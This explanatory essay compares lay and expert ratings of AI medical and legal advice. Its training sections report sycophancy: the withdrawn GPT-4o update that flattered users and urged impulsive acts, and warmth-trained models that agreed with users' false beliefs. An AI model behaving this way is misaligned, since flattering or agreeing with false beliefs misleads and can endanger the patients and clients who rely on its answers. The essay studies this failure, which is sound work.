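Chi and colleagues describe endorsement as a blind spot of ratings based on preference. Lay raters did miss much of it, but they were also slow to report it where it was absent. They ticked soothing much more freely, which raised their detection rate and their false alarms together. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives nearly the same result for all three behaviours:

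Soothe: 86 − 41 = 45 points

Reframe: 67 − 20 = 47 points

Endorse: 60 − 14 = 46 points

Lay people may have been about as able to distinguish endorsement as the other behaviours, but more reluctant to say it was present. Telling someone that her sister was wrong to shout at her can sound like ordinary sympathy. The trained raters also found endorsement difficult. They agreed with each other no better than the average lay rating agreed with them, although averaging gives the lay figure an advantage.

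Lay raters correctly guessed which instructions had produced a reply 48 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance, so they noticed some differences in style. But they rated the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful, and the default replies scored about the same (2.73 out of 4).

### Length, structure and tone

When people can't judge accuracy directly, they may rely on features of an answer that are easier to see. Many studies find that these features correlate with high ratings. To show that a feature causes the high ratings, researchers have to change it while keeping everything else as constant as possible.

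In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the length of an explanation affects people's confidence in an answer. They showed 179 people answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, had given to quiz questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The same answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

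People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. The extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, a typical participant would have been more confident in the correct answer 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with none, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The difference between long explanations and none is small enough to be chance.

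Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until texts became repetitive, but this is only a correlation, since longer texts may also have been better. And in the British legal experiments, people preferred GPT-4o's answers to longer ones written by lawyers.

The effect of structure is harder to assess. ChatGPT's popular physiotherapy reply had numbered sections, but it was also much longer than the human reply. Neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Hosking and colleagues varied headings or lists separately from other features.

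There is stronger evidence that tone affects which errors lay raters miss. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, asking for an assertive style lowered the share of texts in which lay raters reported false facts from 4.3 to 2.2 percent, although the researchers found slightly more errors. Asking for a cautious style raised the share. Many of the cautious texts were also shorter and had fewer claims to get wrong, so the style changed the content as well as the tone.

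Explicit statements of confidence strongly affect how much people trust an answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted answers beginning "I am sure" most, those beginning "I am somewhat sure" less, and those beginning "I am not sure" least. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after reading different phrases of this kind.

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on it |
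|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

A plain answer with no claim of certainty can therefore get more trust than one that says "pretty sure".

Tone seemed to matter much less in the medical survey by Denecke and Gabarron, but that study didn't vary tone independently of accuracy. Its results also suggest that the influence can run the other way. Averaging the participants' scores for how confident the chatbot sounded, from 1 to 7, gives the following:

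| Answer | Written to sound confident | Written to sound tentative |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Inaccurate | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The intended tone made almost no difference, while accuracy made a difference of more than a point. People may have perceived more confidence in advice they already believed. This could partly explain a correlation between perceived confidence and high ratings, such as the 0.68 that Hosking and colleagues report.

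### Technical language and warmth

Technical language had a weaker effect than assertiveness. Lay raters reported false facts about equally often in simple and technical texts, and the researchers found fewer errors in the technical ones. However, Hosking and colleagues found slightly higher quality ratings for complex texts. This only modestly supports the suggestion that the difficult wording of GPT-4o's legal answers made them seem better.

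Warmth is the least certain of the cues. Chatbots often get high scores for both empathy and quality in the same study, but a kind answer may also be thorough. The study by Chi and colleagues is closer to an experiment, because it instructed GPT-5.6 to act as a friend or a therapist and compared the replies with its default ones. Both instructions made the replies more soothing, by about one-third and one-half of a standard deviation, but helpfulness ratings didn't change detectably. Soothing was already common, with each kind present in at least 80 percent of replies across the three sets of instructions combined. The study didn't include deliberately cold answers, so it can't show how people would respond to one, or whether a warm answer would stop them from noticing a medical error.

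### What an "AI" label does

Labelling advice as AI-generated tends to make people trust it less, whether or not it contains an error. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same four medical exchanges, on stopping smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and reflux. They told some participants that a physician had written the advice, some that AI had, and others that a physician had worked with AI. ChatGPT-3.5 had drafted all the advice, and a physician had edited it.

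People found the advice less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI was involved, and were less willing to follow it, even when they thought a physician had helped. The effect on reliability in the first of the two studies was small, at 0.28 standard deviations. Assuming the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the physician group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI group about 58 percent of the time. The label didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand, or how many saved a link to the service that had supposedly produced it.

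Reis and colleagues couldn't test whether the "AI" label makes people better at finding errors, because a physician had checked all the advice. The MIT experiment provides tentative evidence that it doesn't. Accurate AI answers scored 0.46 points higher for trust than inaccurate ones under the "doctor" label, but only 0.17 points higher under the "AI" label. Nobody tested whether those gaps differed significantly.

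Later studies found similar penalties for disclosing AI use. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports that 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic when told that the physician used AI, even for administrative work. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred AI advice for 27 percent of dilemmas at first, 47 percent after seeing its quality, and 54 percent when they didn't know the source. Seeing medical or legal advice from AI may not have the same effect, because lay people can't easily judge its quality.

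Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, compared how the stated source of advice and its content affected its credibility. They told 1,502 American adults that advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated its credibility at 3.53 when it was attributed to the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much. Intuitive advice scored 3.46, and advice that the researchers considered accurate but counterintuitive scored 3.12. The gap between intuitive and counterintuitive advice was 0.48 for chest pain and 0.20 for diet.

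Lay raters who judge accuracy by common sense will reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. But it was reasonable for them to be cautious about the counterintuitive advice to treat acid reflux instead of going to hospital for chest pain. A patient who wrongly follows that advice risks far more than one who makes an unnecessary trip. The researchers also described counterintuitive diet advice as accurate when it endorsed full-fat dairy for someone with high cholesterol, but that advice is more disputed than their description suggests.

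### Warnings, sources and stated uncertainty

General warnings don't seem to help much. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, the share of people who would seek a second opinion on answers with a disclaimer ranged from 50 percent to 89 percent, with the highest figure for inaccurate heartburn advice. But about 88 percent also wanted a second opinion on the inaccurate chest pain and rash advice, which had no disclaimer. People seemed to respond more to the advice itself than to the warning. The wording of the disclaimers varied, so a more specific one might work better. In the Princeton thesis, warnings shown before a legal conversation had no significant effect on trust.

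Supporting sources can help people check a claim, but they may also make people more certain of a wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true using retrieved passages, explanations by a language model, or both. When they judged wrongly, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People without any aid had low confidence throughout, which was appropriate because they were mostly guessing. People were less confident with explanations than with passages, whether they were right or wrong. A patient who checks citations could also miss an omission, because sources can support every sentence in an answer that leaves out the most important point.

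Stated uncertainty is the most promising aid, provided it reflects the model's real chance of being right. In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the model's internal probabilities ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 75 to 78 percent of the time, while people reading the model's ordinary explanations did so about 59 to 60 percent of the time. The researchers then used ratings from their second experiment to simulate a chatbot that says "I am not sure" when its internal confidence is low and "I am sure" when it is high. In this simulation, people's trust followed accuracy more closely.

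On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer, and the better-matched wording didn't make their choices more accurate. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. When participants overruled the model, their own answers were correct 33 percent of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were correct 39 percent of the time. A patient is better off than a quiz participant because she can take a doubtful answer to a doctor.

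The method would be less useful for the errors that are hardest to see, such as omissions. The probabilities measured whether the model's chosen answer to a quiz question was correct. Every statement in the long reply about the sore calf could score highly even though the reply doesn't tell the patient to have her leg examined that day.

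## What happens when models are trained on lay approval?

Training a model on lay approval usually raises its lay ratings, but the answers improve only to the extent that lay people prefer better answers. If they prefer a style that is more common in answers with errors, training can make the answers worse while their ratings rise.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

The simplest way to use lay approval is to have a model write several answers to a question and keep the one that lay people score highest. Suppose that each answer's lay score is the sum of two parts:

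lay score = quality + style

Quality is what an expert would score, and style is everything else that affects the rating, such as length or a confident tone. Suppose also that the two are independent and follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 2 for style. The standard deviation of the lay score is then

√(1² + 2²) = √5 ≈ 2.24

The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The winning answer therefore beats a typical one by

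1.766 × √5 ≈ 3.95 units

Quality contributes 1 of the 5 units of variance in the lay score, so on average it contributes a fifth of the gain:

3.95 × 1/5 ≈ 0.79 units

The other 3.16 units of the rise in ratings come from style. Quality does improve, but a developer who attributed the whole rise to better advice would overestimate the improvement fivefold. An expert choosing from the same 16 answers by quality alone would have gained 1.77 units of quality. Having the model write more answers would increase the gains in both quality and style, but quality would still account for a fifth of the rise in ratings.

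The result is worse if the style people like tends to go with errors. A reply to the woman with the sore calf is more soothing if it doesn't mention a blood clot, for example. If r is the correlation between quality and style, the average change in quality is

1.766 × (1 + 2r) / √(5 + 4r)

| Correlation between quality and style | Change in lay score | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.95 | +0.79 |
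| −0.25 | +3.53 | +0.44 |
| −0.50 | +3.06 | 0 |
| −0.75 | +2.50 | −0.62 |

The lay score rises in every row, so a developer can't tell from a favourable user test which row applies. A correlation below −0.5 is strong and probably unusual for questions in general, but more plausible when the correct answer is unwelcome or frightening.

### From selection to training

Developers more often use a reward model to adjust the chatbot itself, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how RLHF affects sycophancy, which it defines as agreeing with a user's belief even when the belief conflicts with the facts or sound judgment.

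They prove that choosing the best of several answers makes a behaviour more common when it is overrepresented among the answers with the highest rewards. Training works in a similar way. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is now the answer's reward and β is how strongly the developer optimizes, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose a model agrees with a patient's false belief in 10 percent of its answers, and the multiplier is on average twice as large for those answers as for the ones that correct her. After training, the share that agree with her is

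(0.10 × 2) / (0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 18 percent

If the model had agreed with her only 1 percent of the time, that share would have risen to 2 percent. Training has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that already gives the right answer almost every time, whatever the user believes.

Weak optimization pushes a model toward agreeing with users or correcting them, depending on which earns the higher average reward. Under strong optimization, a few agreeable answers with extremely high rewards can push the model toward agreement even if agreement earns less on average. A small average preference for agreement in the ratings therefore isn't enough to predict the effect of strong optimization.

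Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that rewards often favoured agreement with the user, and that this bias predicted how the model's behaviour would change. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. A developer who wants to penalize only agreement with false beliefs has to know which beliefs are false, and in medicine and law that often takes an expert.

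### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after giving too much weight to users' approval. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It had mixed evidence before the launch:

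| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' warning was vague, since none of them had explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about the change in tone. They were also experienced model designers, so the episode doesn't show whether physicians or lawyers would have caught the problem. But the trial measured only how users responded, so its good result was no reason to dismiss doubts about anything else. Expert reviews of the previous version couldn't have revealed the change either, so reviewers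 need a new sample after each update.

We can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said other changes may have contributed, including changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Later research makes memory a plausible contributor. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else made little difference.

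In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help with flattery if people tire of it. It would help less with medical advice, since most sore calves get better regardless of the advice, and users may therefore stay satisfied with a bad answer.

In its fuller account in May 2025, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials looked good.

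### Training models to be warm

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to change only the style of the training answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer without changing the content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. The models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, are now old.

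*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a 2025 preprint, took its medical questions from MedQA, a set of exam questions with known answers. The researchers reworded them to sound like questions from the public. For example, "A 15-year-old boy presents with" became "My brother, a 15-year-old". GPT-4o scored the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its scores against human judgments.

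| Questions | Average rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The average rise, adjusted for model and question type, was 7.4 points. The rises of 10 to 30 points in the abstract are presumably for particular models or conditions.

The warm models fell further behind the original models when users expressed sadness (a gap of 11.9 points) or stated a false belief (11 points). Both situations are likely in medicine, where a worried patient often has her own theory about what is wrong. The Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026) cites the popular myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models label it false, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

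The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the replies. The change in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on rewritten replies doesn't by itself explain the warm models' errors. The warm models' shorter answers don't explain them either, because adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the increase in errors.

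These experiments support the idea that a more pleasing style can reduce accuracy, but they don't show that training on user ratings has this effect. The models were trained on warm replies whether or not users preferred them to the originals. Users may not prefer warmer replies, since lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study didn't find the more soothing ones detectably more helpful. Developers may also be able to train for warmth and accuracy together.

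### How much do raters prefer agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that human ratings encourage sycophancy. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful answer. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer the workers chose. But they also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

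The researchers also tested a preference model that was trained partly on such choices and used to train Claude 2. For 266 common misconceptions, it scored an answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. People judging similar pairs without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions.

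More generally, training on human approval can make people more likely to approve of wrong answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the preference for agreement again in HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by people comparing chatbots on a public website, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user.

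| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

People preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, but ties were the most common result. Some of this preference was justified, because a good answer should agree with a correct claim. When users made correct factual claims, the gap was above 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

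The datasets differ most when agreeing with the user would be wrong. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The results may depend on who the raters are, what they are asked and which questions they see. None of these figures is specific to medical or legal advice.

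Even when raters have good reason to prefer answers that agree with the user, training on that preference could teach a model the wrong lesson. If the user is right in most of the training conversations, the model could learn that agreement is rewarded, and then agree with users who are wrong.

In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a reward can amplify agreement. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from AI judges rather than on these datasets. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one judge rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two groups of models grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3.0 points after 1,000. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. When they chose 20 values at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it.

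### When preference training helps

Selecting answers with a preference model can also reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers deferred less to users' false beliefs and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback became more biased towards what users liked. The same preference model can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on how a developer uses it and which answers the language model initially produces.

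In another test, Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to agree with users' misconceptions, then had a judge select the best of 4,096 answers. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75 percent of the time when the judge was Claude 2's preference model, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Expert judgments could close this gap, although no physician or lawyer will read that many answers to one question.

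These results concern truthfulness on general questions. They don't show whether physicians or lawyers would rate a model's answers more highly after the model was trained on lay preferences. The first worked example suggests they could, since selecting by lay score improved quality by 0.79 units.

Sycophancy varies widely among more recent models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent their 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. Without a user profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 47.9 percent, with some Claude models near the low end. Some developers can evidently keep this fault rare, at least on this test. The researchers compared finished models, so we can't tell which training methods made the difference. A model that almost never agrees with a false belief can still fail to mention the deadline for a legal claim when the user hasn't asked about it.

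## When is the professional's rating unreliable or beside the point?

An expert's rating deserves less weight when the expert knows that AI wrote the answer, or when colleagues would have judged it differently. Experts also can't tell from the text alone whether a patient will understand the advice and act on it. Some experts object to an answer because they think a chatbot shouldn't give that kind of advice, whether or not the advice is right.

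### Physicians who knew the source

The four physicians who sorted GPT-3's answers for the MIT experiment knew that AI had written them. Shekar and colleagues ran another experiment to test whether this affected their ratings. Three of the four also rated the HealthTap doctors' replies to the same 150 questions, again knowing the source. Six other physicians from the same institutions rated the answers blind. Three of them read the AI answers to 75 questions and the doctors' replies to the other 75, and the other three read the remaining answers. Each answer therefore had three blind ratings and three from physicians who knew its source.

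| Measure | P value for AI vs doctors, source known | P value for AI vs doctors, blind |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | <0.001 | 0.23 |
| Strength | 0.003 | 0.57 |
| Completeness | <0.001 | 0.27 |

The physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers lower than the doctors' replies on all three measures, but the ratings from those who didn't know it showed no significant difference.

Bias against AI is the obvious explanation, but the three physicians who knew the source were different people from the blind physicians. They may have happened to share a dislike of GPT-3's style, which could explain the result. General strictness can't explain it, because a strict physician would have marked down both kinds of answer. The three also read both answers to every question, rating the AI answers first, whereas each blind physician read only one answer per question. Reading a second answer can change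 what a physician expects a good one to contain.

The very small P values don't rule out these explanations. They reflect how consistently three physicians rated 150 pairs of answers, and can't show how other physicians would have rated them. A better test would give physicians the same answers with randomly chosen labels, as the researchers did with lay people.

If the label did make the physicians stricter, some answers in the low-accuracy group would have passed a blind review, and the lay people who accepted those answers were less mistaken than the main experiment suggests.

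### Lawyers and the same document under two labels

*It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* did test random labels, with 33 lawyers and 42 law students. The researchers wrote two one-page documents without using AI. In both, a tenant acknowledges a debt for unpaid rent, and both met the requirements of Czech law. One was about 200 words long and the other about 250. About half of the participants saw the shorter document labelled as AI-generated and the longer one as human-crafted. The others saw the labels reversed.

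| Correctness (1 to 5) | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter document | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| Longer document | 4.87 | 4.44 |

The AI label lowered a document's correctness score by almost half a point, whichever document carried it. Of the participants, 35 scored the document labeled "human" as more correct, 7 scored the one labeled "AI" as more correct, and 33 scored them equally. The gap in language quality was slightly larger, with average scores of 4.55 for the "human" label and 3.97 for the "AI" label.

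Length affected ratings about as much as the label did. Under the same label, the longer document scored about 0.4 points higher for correctness. Some of the extra text was substantive, since it specified which account the tenant should pay into, but both documents were legally sufficient.

Participants' comments suggest that the label mostly affected matters of taste. The complaints were about structure and wording, and nobody said that either document failed to meet the legal requirements. One participant called a paragraph "artificial" while acknowledging that it gave the same information as the other document. Correctness scores differed between the labels by 0.62 points among students and 0.31 among lawyers, but the gap between the groups could be chance (P = 0.22), so we can't conclude that experience protects against the bias.

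Neither document contained a legal error, which limits what we can learn from the experiment about finding errors. A suspicious lawyer might read a faulty contract more carefully and catch more errors, but when the documents are sound, extra suspicion can only lead to unnecessary objections.

If experts mark down all AI answers equally because they come from AI, this matters mainly when the answers are compared with a doctor's or lawyer's, or when an answer has to reach a fixed score. Blind rating prevents this penalty only if experts don't recognise the chatbot's style.

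### Agreement about sources, disagreement about answers

Experts' ratings can be biased in one direction, but experts can also disagree with each other, so that the result depends on which expert does the rating. Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, surveyed 52 physicians in the spring of 2025. Each physician read three questions from r/AskDocs and ranked three unlabelled answers to each. One answer was by a verified physician and the other two were by GPT-4 and Meta AI, both now old systems.

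GPT-4 had an average rank of 1.63, Meta AI 1.83 and the physicians 2.53, where 1 is best. The physicians' answers came last in every region and at every level of experience.

The survey is too small to show whether physicians' preferences differ by region. Only one participant practised in Europe, so Meta AI's reported lead there comes from one person's rankings of three sets of answers. Nine participants had more than 15 years of experience, and 28 had less than five. Brooks and colleagues ran no significance tests on these groups.

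The averages also hide disagreement about individual answers. Physicians preferred the human reply to GPT-4's in 32 of 150 comparisons, and they favoured GPT-4 over Meta AI by only 86 to 64. Brooks and colleagues told participants that there was no right or wrong order and didn't calculate an agreement statistic. We can't tell whether the physicians who preferred the human replies had noticed errors in GPT-4's or had different tastes.

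Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, measured disagreement directly, though their raters were medical students. They collected 2,800 answers from 28 AI systems to 100 questions about hospital stays. In one, a relative asked whether an 88-year-old woman had needed antibiotics, and her record showed she had developed pneumonia. Three students judged whether each answer addressed the question, whether it used the hospital record and whether it used general medical knowledge.

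| Judgment | All three students agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 40.2% | 0.35 |
| Uses the record | 66.0% | 0.22 |
| Uses general knowledge | 45.0% | 0.16 |

The kappa is Fleiss' version, which extends Cohen's to more than two raters. Some of the disagreement was about fine distinctions. When the researchers combined "yes" and "partially", kappa for whether the response answered the question rose from 0.35 to 0.55. Physicians might also have agreed more than students.

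Disagreement matters most for rare, serious faults. The students could mark an answer's general knowledge as "conflicting", meaning contradictory or incorrect. They did so in 319 of 8,400 judgments, but only 40 answers received this mark from two or more students. Those 40 answers account for 80 to 120 of the marks, so another 199 to 239 answers received it from only one student.

| Rule for combining the three judgments | Answers counted as conflicting |
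|---|---|
| At least two students marked it | 40 (1.4%) |
| Statistical model that estimates each rater's reliability | 224 (8.0%) |
| At least one student marked it | 239 to 279 (8.5% to 10.0%) |

The same judgments can therefore produce a fault rate of 1.4 percent or 10 percent, depending on the rule used to calculate it. A developer who reports only that "experts found faults in 1.4 percent of answers" has left out that rule.

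### What one verdict is worth

A single physician's score can be mostly noise when the answers are similar in quality. In the test of three 2025 models by Afolabi and colleagues, the average of five physicians' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.49. The standard formula for working back from a panel of five to one typical member gives

0.49 / (5 − 4 × 0.49) ≈ 0.16

Only about a sixth of the variation in one physician's scores would reflect real differences between the answers. By the same formula, raising that share to 80% would require averaging the scores of about 21 physicians per answer. One physician's opinion is more reliable when the answers differ greatly, as in the German test of questions about medicines, where three physicians nearly always preferred the same answer.

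Averaging works well for scores, but a panel looking for dangerous errors also needs a rule for when to act on a flag. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a serious error. Suppose also that each physician notices such an error 60 percent of the time and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound answers, and that the physicians' mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Faulty answers caught (of 10) | Sound answers flagged (of 90) |
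|---|---|---|
| One physician decides | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| At least two of three flag it | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| At least one of three flags it | 9.4 | 24.4 |

When several physicians review an answer, majority voting removes most of the false alarms but catches hardly any more errors than one physician does. Acting on a flag from any physician catches nearly all the errors but produces many false alarms. Using several physicians would help less in practice if they had similar training and tended to miss the same errors.

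Majority voting can also discard a correct warning that depends on specialist knowledge. In Armbruster and colleagues' study, specialists marked 16 ChatGPT answers as potentially harmful, and a majority vote would have dismissed the concerns about 15 of them. Whether those concerns were right depends on the medical evidence, not on how many raters shared them.

In adjudication, experts re-examine a disputed answer along with the reasons for the objection. In the invented example, about 34 of the 100 answers would have at least one flag, so the adjudicators could concentrate on those. Some disputes would end quickly once someone looked up the disputed fact, but others would remain because physicians reasonably differ about how cautious to be. For those answers, recording the split is more honest than forcing a single verdict, because a developer should know that one physician in three would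 have advised the patient differently.

### From good advice to a good decision

Even a unanimous panel judges only the text. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after a member of the public starts talking to a chatbot. The Oxford-led randomised study ran between August and October 2024 with 1,298 participants in Britain.

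The researchers began with an expert answer key. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed unanimously on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The study therefore excludes situations in which doctors would dispute what to do. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario's symptoms.

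The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three models that are now old: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most relied on an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant was given up to two scenarios, and for each one chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 responses.

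The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the participants using the models had named one, about 47 percent of the control group would have.

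GPT-4o's success rate was 29 points lower when it talked to a person than when it worked alone. Some participants hadn't given it enough information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the missing symptoms came up later in only seven of those. An expert reading the transcripts could notice this and fault the chatbot for not asking, as the attorneys in the study by Escher and colleagues did.

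The rate then fell by at least another 31 points between what GPT-4o suggested and what participants wrote down. An expert can't see this loss in the transcript, because it depends on what the user does with the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7 percent were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

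Two people sent a chatbot very similar messages describing the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and it told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A physician who reviewed only the first conversation would have given it a good rating.

Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the human participants with AI systems that played patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, much more often than people did, and their results didn't predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

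The participants were not ill, and someone with a frightening headache might read the advice more carefully or panic. Newer models may also ask better questions. But the study used the right kind of measure to test whether advice works. Doctors defined a good outcome, and the researchers observed whether lay people reached it. A satisfaction rating can't replace that observation either, since a participant may find an answer clear and still stay at home when she needs an ambulance.

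### Should a chatbot apply the law to someone's case?

Experts and users can also disagree about an answer when nobody disputes its accuracy. Cheong, Xia and colleagues held workshops with legal experts on when chatbots should give legal advice, reported in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (2024). The experts favoured giving people relevant information over telling them what to do in their own case. Schneiders and colleagues summarise the recommendation as limiting chatbots to "non-opinion facts", such as facts about particular laws.

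American law makes a similar distinction. Anyone may explain the law in general, but in most states only a licensed lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation. Software has made this distinction harder to maintain. In 1999, a federal court found that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing wills and other documents, counted as practising law, and the Texas legislature responded by exempting software that carried a disclaimer. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *A profession at the crossroads* (2024) points out that a user can now upload a statute, describe her circumstances and ask a chatbot how the statute applies to her.

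Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what she can do after being dismissed for being pregnant. A general answer says that claims have a time limit and suggests where to find help, while a specific one gives her deadline and a draft of her first letter. The specific answer is more useful if it is right, but she could lose the claim if it is based on a mistake about her employment or on the wrong country's law.

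Lawyers have good reasons to be cautious about AI-generated legal answers. Chatbot users have fewer protections than clients, who can complain about a lawyer or sue for malpractice, and who speak to the lawyer in confidence. Some mistakes are also irreversible, such as missing a deadline in a deportation case.

Supporters of wider access to justice reply that many people can't afford a lawyer, so refusing to give specific advice may leave them with no help at all. A lawyer grading a chatbot's answer naturally compares it with competent legal work, while a tenant without money for a solicitor compares it with facing her landlord alone. Lawyers also have an interest in the rule against unlicensed practice. Escher and colleagues cite research which found that lawyers file more complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few cases of serious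 injury to consumers in a given year. Some injuries may go unreported, however, because clients often can't tell that advice has harmed them.

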